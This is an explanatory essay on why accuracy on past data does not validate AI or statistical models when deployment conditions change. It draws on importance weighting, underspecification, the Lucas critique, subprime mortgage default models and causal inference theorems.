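# Whether predictive accuracy validates AI behaviour under large changes in deployment conditions

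## What accuracy on past data measures

Lenders use AI systems to predict who will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to predict which patients will fall ill. Buyers and developers usually compare such systems by predictive accuracy, meaning how closely a model's predictions match outcomes in a part of the historical record that was not used to fit it. Validation requires more than this accuracy. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an international quality standard's definition of validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of "a specific intended use or application". A claim of validation therefore has to name a use and its deployment conditions, which are everything the system encounters in use, including its inputs, users, tools and environment, and the way people respond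 to it.

An accuracy figure supports a claim of validation to the extent that deployment conditions resemble those in the past data. How far that support extends depends on how the evaluator obtained the figure.

### Held-out testing and back-testing

In held-out testing, a developer sets aside part of the data, fits the model to the rest, and scores its predictions on the part set aside. This catches a model that has memorised its examples. The score also estimates future error, but only if new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, as *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) states. The paper describes an early NIST handwriting competition in which Census workers wrote the training samples and high-school students wrote the official test samples. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out Census writing did substantially worse on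 the students' writing, although the 1% figure was accurate for Census workers. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later mixed both groups into the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This made the two sets match again, but did not show how a system would perform on a third group of writers.

Random splitting can also put a misleading cue, such as a mark that reveals which hospital took an X-ray, in both halves of the record. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that a model can then score well without the competence its users attribute to it.

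In back-testing, the evaluator fits a model to data up to some date, predicts what came next, and compares the predictions with what happened. Banks do this routinely, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, lists it among the ways to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, but the method also applies to them. Thomas and colleagues scored 19 open-source language models on 12 dated datasets to test how well a score from one year predicts the score in a later year. The prediction error grew steadily with the age of the score. Using only the latest year's score, instead of the average over all past years, cut the mean error by about a third. The direction of drift differed by task. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, did better on more recent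 questions about the news and worse on more recent scientific citations.

A back-test is harder to pass than a test on a shuffled split, but it only covers changes that the record contains. Back-testing a US credit model on data from 2012 to 2019, for example, doesn't show how the model would perform in a recession, because the US had none in those years.

### Error under the old distribution and the new

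Let $P$ be the distribution that produced the historical record and $Q$ the distribution of cases in deployment. For a model $f$ that predicts an outcome $y$ from an input $x$, let the loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ measure how bad each prediction is. The expected errors are

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Held-out testing estimates $R_P$, but the person relying on the system needs to know $R_Q$. More historical test data improves the estimate of both when $P$ and $Q$ are the same, but only the estimate of $R_P$ when they differ.

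Statisticians have a standard correction, importance weighting, which counts each historical case in proportion to how much more common it is in deployment. With $p$ and $q$ as the two densities,

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[w(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad w(x,y)=\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}.$$

If only the frequencies of the inputs have changed, the weight simplifies to $q(x)/p(x)$, the form that *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) gives. An evaluator can estimate this ratio from deployment inputs before knowing any outcomes.

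The correction needs $P$ to cover $Q$. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that it is exact when every kind of case in deployment also occurs in the historical distribution. They also prove that when $Q$ has cases that $P$ lacks, the reweighted error is too low for every model, given a loss that is always above zero. The reason is simple enough. A missing case has no historical examples to carry its weight, so its contribution drops out of the sum:

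$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[w\,\ell\big]+\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell\cdot\mathbf{1}\{p(x,y)=0\}\big].$$

The last term is the error on cases outside the record, and the record contains no information about its size.

Reweighting past error rates can mislead when the new conditions include some that are absent from the record. Suppose a lender's record divides evenly between calm months, in which a default model errs on 2% of loans, and weak months, in which it errs on 6%. The model's historical error is 4%. If the coming year is one-fifth calm and four-fifths weak, reweighting gives 5.2%, which is correct if the error rate within each kind of month stays the same. Suppose instead that the year is 10% calm, 50% weak and 40% a severe slump that the record does not contain. The reweighted error is 0.1 × 2% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.2%, which is *lower* than the historical figure, although conditions are worse,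 because it omits errors in the slump. The true error is 3.2% plus 0.4 times the error rate in the slump, so it could be anywhere from 3.2% to 43.2%. An analyst could rescale the weights to sum to one and report 5.3%, but that assumes, without evidence from the record, that the slump resembles a blend of calm and weak months.

Fang and colleagues offer a repair that uses labelled examples from the new distribution. In one demonstration, they train a classifier on points from the left half of a two-by-two grid and test it on the whole grid. Ordinary reweighting works in one version of the grid and fails completely in another, while their method works in both with as few as one added example per square. Someone validating a system before conditions change has no such examples. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) states that if the old and new distributions share nothing, and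 nobody has prior knowledge linking them, one generally cannot learn anything about the new from the old.

### Three ways for conditions to change

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes while the chance of each outcome given the input, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a navigation app fitted to weekday commuters gets more long trips and fewer short ones in the holiday season, but a given road in given traffic still takes as long to drive. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that covariate shift biases even cross-validation, which rotates the part of the data held out for testing. Reweighting the recorded trips can remove the bias if they include enough long ones.

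If the city instead lowers its speed limits, driving the same road at the same hour takes longer, so the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. If the app does not take speed limits as an input, its inputs can look the same as before, and monitoring them may not reveal the change. To detect it, the evaluator has to see late arrivals or know about the new limits.

An intervention sets the value of a variable that an evaluator previously only observed. For example, doctors prescribe blood-pressure tablets to people at risk, so in health records, people who take them may well have more heart disease than people who don't. A predictive model can rightly treat the prescription as a warning sign. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that predictive models commonly give these drugs a coefficient with the opposite sign to their causal effect. Anyone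 using that coefficient to guide treatment would wrongly advise patients to stop taking their tablets. Fixing the coefficient at its causal value makes the model less accurate on the records, so choosing the more accurate model means choosing the one that would mislead treatment decisions.

In the usual notation, $P(y\mid x)$ describes outcomes among people who happened to have the value $x$, and $P(y\mid do(x))$ describes outcomes if someone sets $x$ for everyone. The two can differ no matter how much data is available. The philosopher James Woodward calls a model invariant under an intervention when it correctly predicts the result. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) draws on him to argue that invariance is a stronger test than reproducing observations. A model may pass this test for some interventions and fail it for others.

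*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that deploying a predictor can itself be an intervention when it informs decisions about bail, treatment or credit. Past decisions also shape the data used to test such systems. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so testing a credit model on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy across all applicants. If the bank trusts the model enough to lend more widely, it will start approving the kinds of applicants it used to refuse, for whom it has no repayment records. The Lucas critique in economics is a related warning that patterns estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

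A shift counts as large when it takes conditions outside the range of the historical data or alters the process that produced the data. The size of the change in any one number is a poor guide. A crowded holiday weekend may double the app's error, yet that error is still easy to estimate from earlier weekends, while a modest cut in the speed limit makes every past journey time less reliable as evidence. Even conditions within the historical range may have too few records for a reliable error estimate. If slump months make up 1 in 200 of the records but half of deployment, each recorded slump month carries a weight of 100, and the estimate rests on very few months. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) lists economic cycles, regulation, demographic change and feedback from the models' own decisions as routine causes of changes in how data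 is produced in credit, fraud detection and health care.

### Predicting the world and predicting the system

The predictions discussed so far are the AI system's predictions about the world, such as whether a borrower will default or how long a journey will take. A person validating the system also predicts how the system itself will behave, such as which treatment it will recommend for patients unlike those in the trial, or how often it will give a harmful answer. AI companies now treat this as a separate research problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues try to estimate how often a language model will misbehave after its public release.

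A system with accurate beliefs about the world can still be hard to predict. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example in which a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a condition that blood pressure also affects. The system has learned the effects of both treatments exactly. A gives a good result for two patients in five, and B for three in five. Its operators then start using it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level.

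Bellot and his co-authors describe two internal models that the system might have, both of which fit all the observed data on blood pressure and outcomes under the two treatments. The models imply opposite choices for the new patients. Under the first, B succeeds for four patients in five and A for one in five. Under the second, A succeeds for four in five and B for two in five. The system will choose whichever treatment does better under its internal model, but no amount of observation in the original population can show which model it has. An evaluator therefore cannot predict what the system will choose for the new patients, even if the system is right about the effects of its decisions in training.

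A system can be predictable without being accurate. A lending rule that refuses everybody is perfectly predictable but useless for judging credit. An evaluator therefore needs evidence for both the system's predictions and the evaluator's own predictions of its behaviour, and accuracy can fail to validate either. The system's accuracy is an average under $P$, and the evaluator's success in predicting its behaviour is also measured under test conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that benchmark performance does not reliably predict how AI models behave in real use, and cites error-prone models whose benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable ones. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) observes that an aggregate score does not explain why a system failed particular cases, and so gives little guidance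 on cases unlike those in the test.

### Probes

When past data doesn't cover the conditions that matter, an evaluator can create them in a probe, which is a deliberate test of how a system, or whatever depends on it, responds to changed conditions.

In a translated-input probe, an analyst or a second model turns a scenario, such as a rise in unemployment, into input values for the system under test, much as banks do in their stress tests. An error in either the translation or the system can make the answer wrong.

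In an output perturbation, researchers replace or shift the system's output and observe the downstream effects. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) writes this intervention as $do(\widetilde{Q}(y\mid x)=q)$, which sets a predictor's output to a chosen value $q$ regardless of what the predictor would otherwise have produced.

A condition perturbation tests how a system responds by changing its environment or internal state. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) injects a change into the data pipeline and compares the model's performance with and without it, keeping all other conditions identical, so that the difference measures the effect of that change alone.

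## Why models with the same record diverge in new conditions

Two models can predict the same past data equally well and still make very different predictions when conditions change. This has four common causes, each of which needs its own check. The new conditions may lie beyond the data, so that each model's prediction depends on the shape of its formula. A model may rely on a feature that used to accompany the cause of the outcome but no longer does. Training may arbitrarily return one of many equally accurate models. People may also change their behaviour in response to the new conditions.

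### Extrapolation beyond the data

Suppose a lender wants to predict the share of its loans that will default from the unemployment rate, $u$. Throughout its records, $u$ stayed between 4% and 6%. An analyst fits two models, which give default rates in percent:

$$d_{\text{linear}}(u)=2+0.5(u-4),\qquad d_{\text{curved}}(u)=2+0.3(u-4)+0.1(u-4)^2.$$

The analyst also fits a decision tree, which sorts past months into groups by unemployment and predicts the average default rate of the group that a new month falls into. Every month with unemployment above 6% falls into the top group, so the tree predicts that group's historical average for all of them.

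| Unemployment | Linear | Curved | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0% | 2.0% | about 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.4% | about 2.5% |
| 6% | 3.0% | 3.0% | about 3.0% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 7.4% | about 3.0% |

At 10% unemployment, the linear model predicts that a lender with $10 billion of equal-sized loans would have $500 million in default. The curved model predicts $740 million, and the tree predicts $300 million. Differences like these can determine whether a bank appears to have enough capital.

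Subtracting one formula from the other shows why the record hides the gap:

$$d_{\text{curved}}(u)-d_{\text{linear}}(u)=0.1\,(u-4)(u-6).$$

The difference is zero at both ends of the record and never exceeds 0.1 points in between, but at 10% unemployment it is 0.1 × 6 × 4 = 2.4 points. The lender would need roughly 100,000 loans observed at 5% unemployment to tell a default rate of 2.5% from one of 2.4%, even if borrowers defaulted independently of each other. More data of the same kind would not show whether the straight line holds above 6%, because a model that follows it up to 6% and then turns sharply upwards fits the record exactly as well.

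Real loan-default models can differ in this way. In *Interpretable machine learning for default risk prediction in stress testing*, Zhao, Zhou and Wan compared a standard logistic regression with a more flexible model on a bank's credit-card loans. The two had comparable predictive accuracy, but the flexible model responded more strongly to the state of the economy. Comparing their accuracy can't show which response is right for a deep recession.

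Extrapolation is the easiest of the four problems to spot, because an evaluator can compare the new inputs with the historical range before running any model. With several inputs, the evaluator also has to check combinations, since a lender may have records of 6% unemployment and records of 8% interest rates but none of both together. Plotting each model's predictions past the edge of the data shows whether they flatten, continue in a straight line or bend. If the models disagree, the historical record isn't enough to determine which is right. Agreement is weaker evidence that the record is sufficient, because two straight-line models may well agree at 10% unemployment even if both are wrong.

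An evaluator can also hold out the most severe part of the record instead of a random part. If the curved formula were true, a straight line fitted only to months with unemployment below 5% would underpredict the default rate at 6% unemployment by about 0.2 points. Even that small error would suggest that the line is too shallow. Older data can extend the range further. The economist Robert Lucas observed in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that forecasters rarely checked their post-war models against figures for 1929 to 1946, although extreme observations were especially valuable according to standard theory.

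### Features that only accompany the cause

A model can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a skin cancer image classifier that relied heavily on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted cancer well in the training images. The marks would be missing in deployment, because the classifier is supposed to help doctors make that judgement.

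Greater accuracy on the record makes this problem worse. The doctors may have used information that the photograph doesn't contain, in which case the most accurate model has to use the ink. Removing the ink will then lower the held-out score, as in the earlier blood-pressure example.

The lender could make the same mistake with missed phone bills. Households that are short of money tend to miss bills, so a model that counts missed bills may predict defaults as accurately as one that uses income and savings. If the phone companies then move everyone to prepaid contracts, missed bills will disappear even though some households are still short of money. The model that counts missed bills will start to rate struggling borrowers as safe, unlike the model that uses income and savings.

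An evaluator can find such a feature by changing it while keeping the rest of the input fixed. D'Amour and colleagues test language models that score how similar two sentences are in this way. They compare the score for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the score for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". A model with no gender association for doctors should give both pairs about the same score. The lender can similarly add or remove missed phone bills in an application and see how much the predicted default rate changes.

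A large response shows that the model uses the feature, but not that using it is a mistake. The evaluator also needs cases in which the feature and the suspected cause do not occur together, such as poor households that already have prepaid phones. If the model does much worse on them than on other poor households, it is relying on the bills. Data from several places or periods also helps, because a relation that depends on local habits is likely to vary between them.

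### Many models with the same score

D'Amour and colleagues wrote mainly about a problem they call underspecification. A training process is underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set a model's starting values, then determine which model the developer gets.

Their simplest example is a simulated epidemic, in which the forecaster even has the correct equations. In a population of $N$ people, let $S$ be the number who can still catch the disease and $I$ the number infected. With transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period of $D$ days, infections change at the rate

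$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S-\frac{I}{D}\;\approx\;\Big(\beta-\frac{1}{D}\Big)I \quad\text{while } S\approx N.$$

Early in the epidemic almost everyone can still catch the disease, so the case counts can be used to estimate only the difference $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average time a patient stays infectious. For example, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ both give growth of 0.2 per day, which doubles infections about every three and a half days. But the standard formula for the peak gives about 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fitted the early data identically but implied peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which forecast the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of $D$. Epidemiologists deal with this by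 using outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

The same thing happens in larger models. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs and changed only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on altered ones.

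Simple models can also diverge in new conditions. Researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes, each using a different representative from every cluster of closely related genetic variants. The models performed similarly on people from the mostly British group that supplied the training data, but their performance varied much more on people outside it. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the best model for the first group would barely help the second.

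These experiments date from 2020, and their error rates are a poor guide to current AI systems. Scale did improve accuracy. A larger classifier, first trained on a much bigger image collection, averaged 46% on low-contrast images, against 9% for ResNet-50. But accuracy varied more between copies of the larger classifier on those images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

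Retraining helps distinguish underspecification from reliance on a misleading cue. If a cue such as the ink raises the held-out score, retrained copies will tend to use it and fail in the same way. If the copies score alike on the record but fail differently in a probe, the record was not enough to choose between them. A developer may then be able to select or train a better model without losing accuracy on the record.

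D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on these images than on the standard test set, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample (287 images, against 3,712) did not easily explain this. Two of the copies had almost the same relation between predicted and actual risk on each of the four familiar camera types, but the relation differed clearly on the new one.

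Retraining with new seeds explores only some of the possible models. Ordinary linear regression has a single best solution, so refitting the lender's linear model would give the same line every time and never reveal the curved alternative. An evaluator therefore needs to vary the type of model and the choice of inputs as well. Even then, a small spread in predictions doesn't prove the models are right, because they may all share an assumption that fails in the new conditions.

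### People who respond to the change

The lender's figures can also stop applying while unemployment stays within its historical range. If the government announces that it will cover the missed payments of anyone who loses a job, some borrowers who would have struggled to keep paying may stop. The default rate at 5% unemployment would then differ from the one the old coefficient implies, because that coefficient describes what borrowers did under the old rules.

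Economists knew of this problem well before Lucas. Trygve Haavelmo, in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), compared it to measuring how a car's speed depends on the position of the accelerator. On a flat, dry road the relation may be very accurate and useful to a driver, but it stops holding once some part of the engine changes. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it still holds when other parts of the system change. Jacob Marschak, in *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953), gave the example of a monopolist who pays a tax on its product. If the tax will stay the same, the firm can choose its best output from past data on output and profit alone. If the tax will change to an untried level, the firm also needs to know its demand and costs separately. Lucas cites this discussion as one of those that anticipated his own.

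The Lucas critique runs as follows.

1. An economic model predicts next period's outcomes $y_{t+1}$ from the current state $y_t$, policy variables $x_t$ and random shocks $\varepsilon_t$. Economists estimate its parameters $\theta$ from past data: $y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,\varepsilon_t)$.
2. These parameters summarise people's decisions, such as how much of a pay rise households spend.
3. Those decisions depend on what people expect to happen, including what they expect the government to do.
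4. When people learn that the government is following a new rule, they change their expectations and then their decisions.
5. The parameters therefore depend on the policy rule. If $\lambda$ describes the rule, the model should contain $\theta(\lambda)$ instead of a fixed $\theta$. A simulation that changes the policy but keeps the old parameters gives the wrong answer, however well the model has forecast.

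Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over short periods. He attributed this partly to forecasters constantly re-estimating their equations and adjusting forecasts to compensate for runs of errors in one direction. If the parameters drift a little each quarter, these corrections keep the next forecast close, even though long-range policy simulations have unlimited variance. For an evaluator, frequent refitting and runs of errors in the same direction are warnings that a model's good record may depend on such corrections.

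His example of an investment tax credit shows how large the error can be. Earlier estimates of how such credits affect purchases of equipment treated each change as permanent. Governments often want the opposite, a temporary credit that leads firms to buy sooner. Suppose that a credit now in force continues next year with probability $p$, and that one now absent appears with probability $q$. If capital costs $r$ a year and equipment loses a fraction $\delta$ of its value, switching the credit on raises the amount of equipment firms want by this multiple of the permanent credit's effect:

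$$\frac{1+r+(q-p)(1-\delta)}{r+\delta}.$$

If firms expect the credit to be permanent, $p=1$ and $q=0$, and the multiple is 1. For a credit that lasts one year and returns after an average of five, $p=0$ and $q=0.2$. With Lucas's values of $r=0.14$ and $\delta=0.15$, the multiple is then 1.31/0.29, or about 4.5. He cautions that this assumes firms adjust fully within a year, and that a more realistic delay would probably reduce the multiple.

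Lucas applied the same reasoning to the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be lower, and output higher, when inflation is high. Suppose output rises by half a percent for each point of unexpected inflation. If people expect 2% and get 4%, output rises by 1%. Data from years when inflation averaged 2% would show a dependable relation between inflation and output. If the government then holds inflation at 4%, people come to expect 4% and the gain in output disappears.

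How much this matters depends on the size of the policy change. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha, in *Modest Policy Interventions* (2003), reply that many changes are too small to alter people's beliefs about the rule policy follows. They call an intervention modest if its effects fall within the usual spread of effects from past policy surprises. In their model of US monetary policy, many of the interventions that the Federal Reserve routinely considers were modest, and an ordinary linear model could forecast their effects. This supports relying on historical relations for a routine quarter-point change in interest rates, for example, but not for a large shift in conditions.

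For larger changes, Lucas proposed estimating how the parameters vary with the policy rule. He thought this was feasible for rules that the government announces and people understand, but not for a series of unexplained decisions. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* applied a version of this idea to existing models of the US economy, letting expectations adjust while simulating different rates of money growth. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that Lucas's strategy is also open to the Lucas critique. For example, people who understand policy rules may also anticipate changes to those rules and act before they happen.

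Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf use a different method in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023). It relies on measured policy shocks, which are policy changes that were not a response to the economy, including news about future policy. In their class of models, people's decisions depend on the path of interest rates they expect, whatever rule produces it. An economist can therefore find a combination of shocks that reproduces the path under a new rule, and add up their measured effects to estimate the effects of that rule. This estimate is robust to the Lucas critique and doesn't require a full model of how people decide.

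The method requires evidence on enough different shocks. It also assumes that effects are additive and proportional to the size of the shocks, which becomes less plausible as the change grows. It does not cover cases in which the rule changes how people interpret what they see. In Lucas's Phillips-curve model, for example, sellers cannot easily tell a rise in the price of their own product from a rise in all prices. A policy that makes the general price level more volatile leads them to respond less to any given price rise.

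### Default models before the subprime crisis

Lucas's examples were mostly calculations. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) tested the argument on US subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit. They believed that securitisation, the sale of loans to investors, had changed how lenders chose borrowers. Lenders sold about 30% of subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

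A lender that keeps a loan has reason to find out whether the borrower's job is secure, or whether someone has inflated the valuation of the house. Investors who buy loans can't verify this soft information, so they pay according to hard information, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Once lenders sell most of their loans, they gain little from collecting soft information. Two borrowers with the same credit score, one from 1998 and one from 2006, may carry different risks because the earlier lender would have turned some applicants away after a conversation.

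The economists fitted a model of loan default to about 268,000 loans from 1997 to 2000. Its inputs were credit score, loan size relative to house value, interest rate, type of loan and how fully the borrower had documented income and assets. They then used the same coefficients to predict defaults within two years on loans from 2001 to 2006. In the table below, the predicted rate is the actual rate minus their average error.

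| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Shortfall as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

The average credit score rose from 611 in 2001 to 639 in 2005, which made borrowers look safer on paper. The model's errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and for those who borrowed most of the value of the house. Soft information should matter most for these borrowers.

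Falling house prices also clearly contributed to the errors, but they do not easily explain the errors on loans made up to 2004. National house prices did not fall over the two years after those loans were made, yet the model still predicted too few defaults. For later loans, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, which cut the average error for 2006 from 25.5 to 15.1 points. They then added the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known in advance. This reduced the error to 6.1 points for 2006, and from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005. Refitting the model and adding the house-price changes together removed about three-quarters of the original error for 2006.

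Two further comparisons support the role of soft information. Borrowers who fully documented their income and assets gave lenders more hard information, so losing soft information should matter less for them. With yearly refitting, the average error on 2006 loans was 9.8 points for these borrowers and 20.1 points for those with little documentation, although both groups lived in largely the same areas. The economists also predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before most of the growth in securitisation, and the errors were about 1 point and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

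Every loan in the data was one that a lender had sold, so the study compares years with more and less securitisation, not sold loans with retained ones. Other steady changes over those years could therefore explain part of the result. For example, cheaper funding may have led lenders to accept riskier borrowers. Rajan and colleagues reply that this should have widened the range of interest rates among borrowers with the same credit score, but the range narrowed.

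An evaluator could have looked for signs that lenders' behaviour had changed. Credit score and loan size relative to house value explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and half of it in 2006, which suggests that lenders had stopped using much of the other information they had about borrowers. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the published version, adds that lenders had an incentive to make loans that rated well on the characteristics reported to investors, even when unreported ones pointed to a worse borrower. An evaluator can therefore ask who selects the cases that reach a model, and whether those people still have a reason to screen them. Defaults were another warning sign, because by the end of 2003 those on the 2001 loans were already a third higher than the model had predicted.

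### Forecasting a railway before it opened

Predictions for conditions outside the record can be accurate. In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues forecast how many commuters would use BART, a rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area that had not yet opened and so had no record of riders. They surveyed people who travelled by car and bus, and estimated how much weight those people gave to cost, travel time, waiting and walking. They then described BART in the same terms and calculated how many people would choose it. They predicted that 6.3% of commuters would use BART, while the official forecast was 15%. The actual share was 6.2%.

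McFadden acknowledged in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2001), that the forecast came so close partly by luck, given its margin of error. It also helped that the new railway's fares and journey times were comparable to those commuters already faced, and that its opening gave them little reason to value time or money differently. A forecast of this kind depends on the weights staying the same, so an evaluator should ask what evidence there is that they will.

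*AI Could Predict the Next Financial Crisis* (Gilson, 2026) describes an AI model that Antonio Coppola and Christopher Clayton built to predict what large investors will buy and sell. Its training data covered 14 years and ended in 2019, but the model accurately predicted trading during the market crash at the start of the COVID pandemic in 2020. This is evidence that some models stay accurate in a crisis.

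The test did not cover what would happen if regulators acted on the model's predictions, which is the use Coppola and Clayton have in mind. Investors might then buy fragile assets because they expect the model to prompt a rescue. Others might avoid the investments the model monitors, and Coppola expects them to move their risks to parts of the financial system that regulators see less clearly.

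## What can be proved about behaviour in unobserved conditions

Forecasts for new conditions sometimes fail badly, as the mortgage models did, and sometimes succeed, as McFadden's railway forecast did. Several theorems show how much an evaluator can learn from the historical record before the new conditions arrive, and what further knowledge would help.

### Two machines with the same log

Suppose a factory machine has a warning light. The machine's log records, for each hour, whether the light was on ($X=1$) and whether the machine stopped ($Y=1$). The light was on in half the hours, the machine stopped in half the hours, and $X=Y$ in 80% of the hours. A model that predicts a stop exactly when the light is on is 80% accurate on this log.

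At least two kinds of machine could produce this log. In a wired machine, the light comes on at random and a circuit connected to it then usually stops the machine, so $X$ causes $Y$. In an overheating machine, a hidden fault overheats the machine in half the hours. The heat always turns on the light and usually stops the machine, but the light itself has no effect.

An engineer then starts tossing a coin each hour to decide whether the light is on or off. The model stays 80% accurate on the wired machine. On the overheating machine the light no longer depends on the heat, so the model is right only half the time. Before the engineer intervened, both machines had $P(Y=1\mid X=1)=0.8$, but $P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))$ is 0.8 for the wired machine and 0.5 for the overheating one.

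The engineer could not work out which of the two machines the factory has from ten more years of the same log, but almost certainly could from 100 hours of coin tosses. The machines differ in accuracy by 30 percentage points, and the margin of error after 100 hours is only about 10 points.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove a general version of this result. They describe a system by its causal mechanisms, each of which gives one variable its value from other variables and unobserved background factors. These mechanisms determine the answers to three kinds of question:

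- Associational questions ask what one observation implies about another, such as how often the machine stops when the light is on.
- Interventional questions ask what would happen if someone set a variable, such as switching on the light.
- Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether the machine would have kept running last Tuesday if the light had stayed off.

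The causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every set of mechanisms, the answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the next. Here "almost every" means that a set of mechanisms drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between association and intervention, because for any set of mechanisms, another set produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about these two levels.

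Supervised learning fits a model to recorded outcomes, so it learns associations. A model that predicts those outcomes perfectly can still be wrong about whether an intervention helps or harms. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. But doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with a symptom that appears only in people who naturally resist the disease. The drug kills everyone else who takes it. If the whole population took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it.

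The absence of a correlation does not show that an intervention would have no effect. Bareinboim and colleagues also construct a case in which treatment and recovery are unrelated in the data, yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from one-half to three-quarters.

The theorem means that an evaluator can infer causes only by adding something to the observations, such as an experiment or knowledge of the mechanisms. A wiring diagram of the factory machine would be enough, for example, if it showed that the light comes on at random and that nothing else affects both the light and the machine.

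Even without such knowledge, the log narrows the range of possible answers. The light was on and the machine stopped in 40% of all hours. Forcing the light on would have changed nothing in those hours, because it was on already. In the half of the hours when the light was off, the log contains no evidence of what switching it on would have done. The share of hours with a stop, if someone kept the light on permanently, must therefore lie between 40% and 90%. In general,

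$$P(y,x)\;\le\;P(y\mid do(x))\;\le\;P(y,x)+1-P(x).$$

This range has width $1-P(x)$, the share of the record in which $x$ did not occur. If $x$ never occurred, the range runs from 0 to 1, so the record alone does not narrow it.

### A bound on error in new conditions

Machine-learning theorists have also looked for a guarantee on error after a shift. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known one in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). It applies to yes-or-no predictions, and to any rule $f$ from a chosen class of rules $H$, such as all straight-line classifiers. With $P$ for the historical distribution and $Q$ for the new one, as before,

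$$R_Q(f)\;\le\;R_P(f)+D_H(P,Q)+\lambda.$$

$R_Q(f)$ and $R_P(f)$ are again the error rates in the new and the historical conditions.

$D_H(P,Q)$ measures how much the inputs have changed, as far as rules in $H$ can detect. Any two rules in $H$ disagree on some fraction of historical inputs and some fraction of new inputs, and $D_H(P,Q)$ is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of rules. (Ben-David and colleagues define a distance twice as large and then halve it.) An evaluator can estimate it from samples of inputs without knowing their outcomes, though sampling adds a further error term that shrinks as the samples grow.

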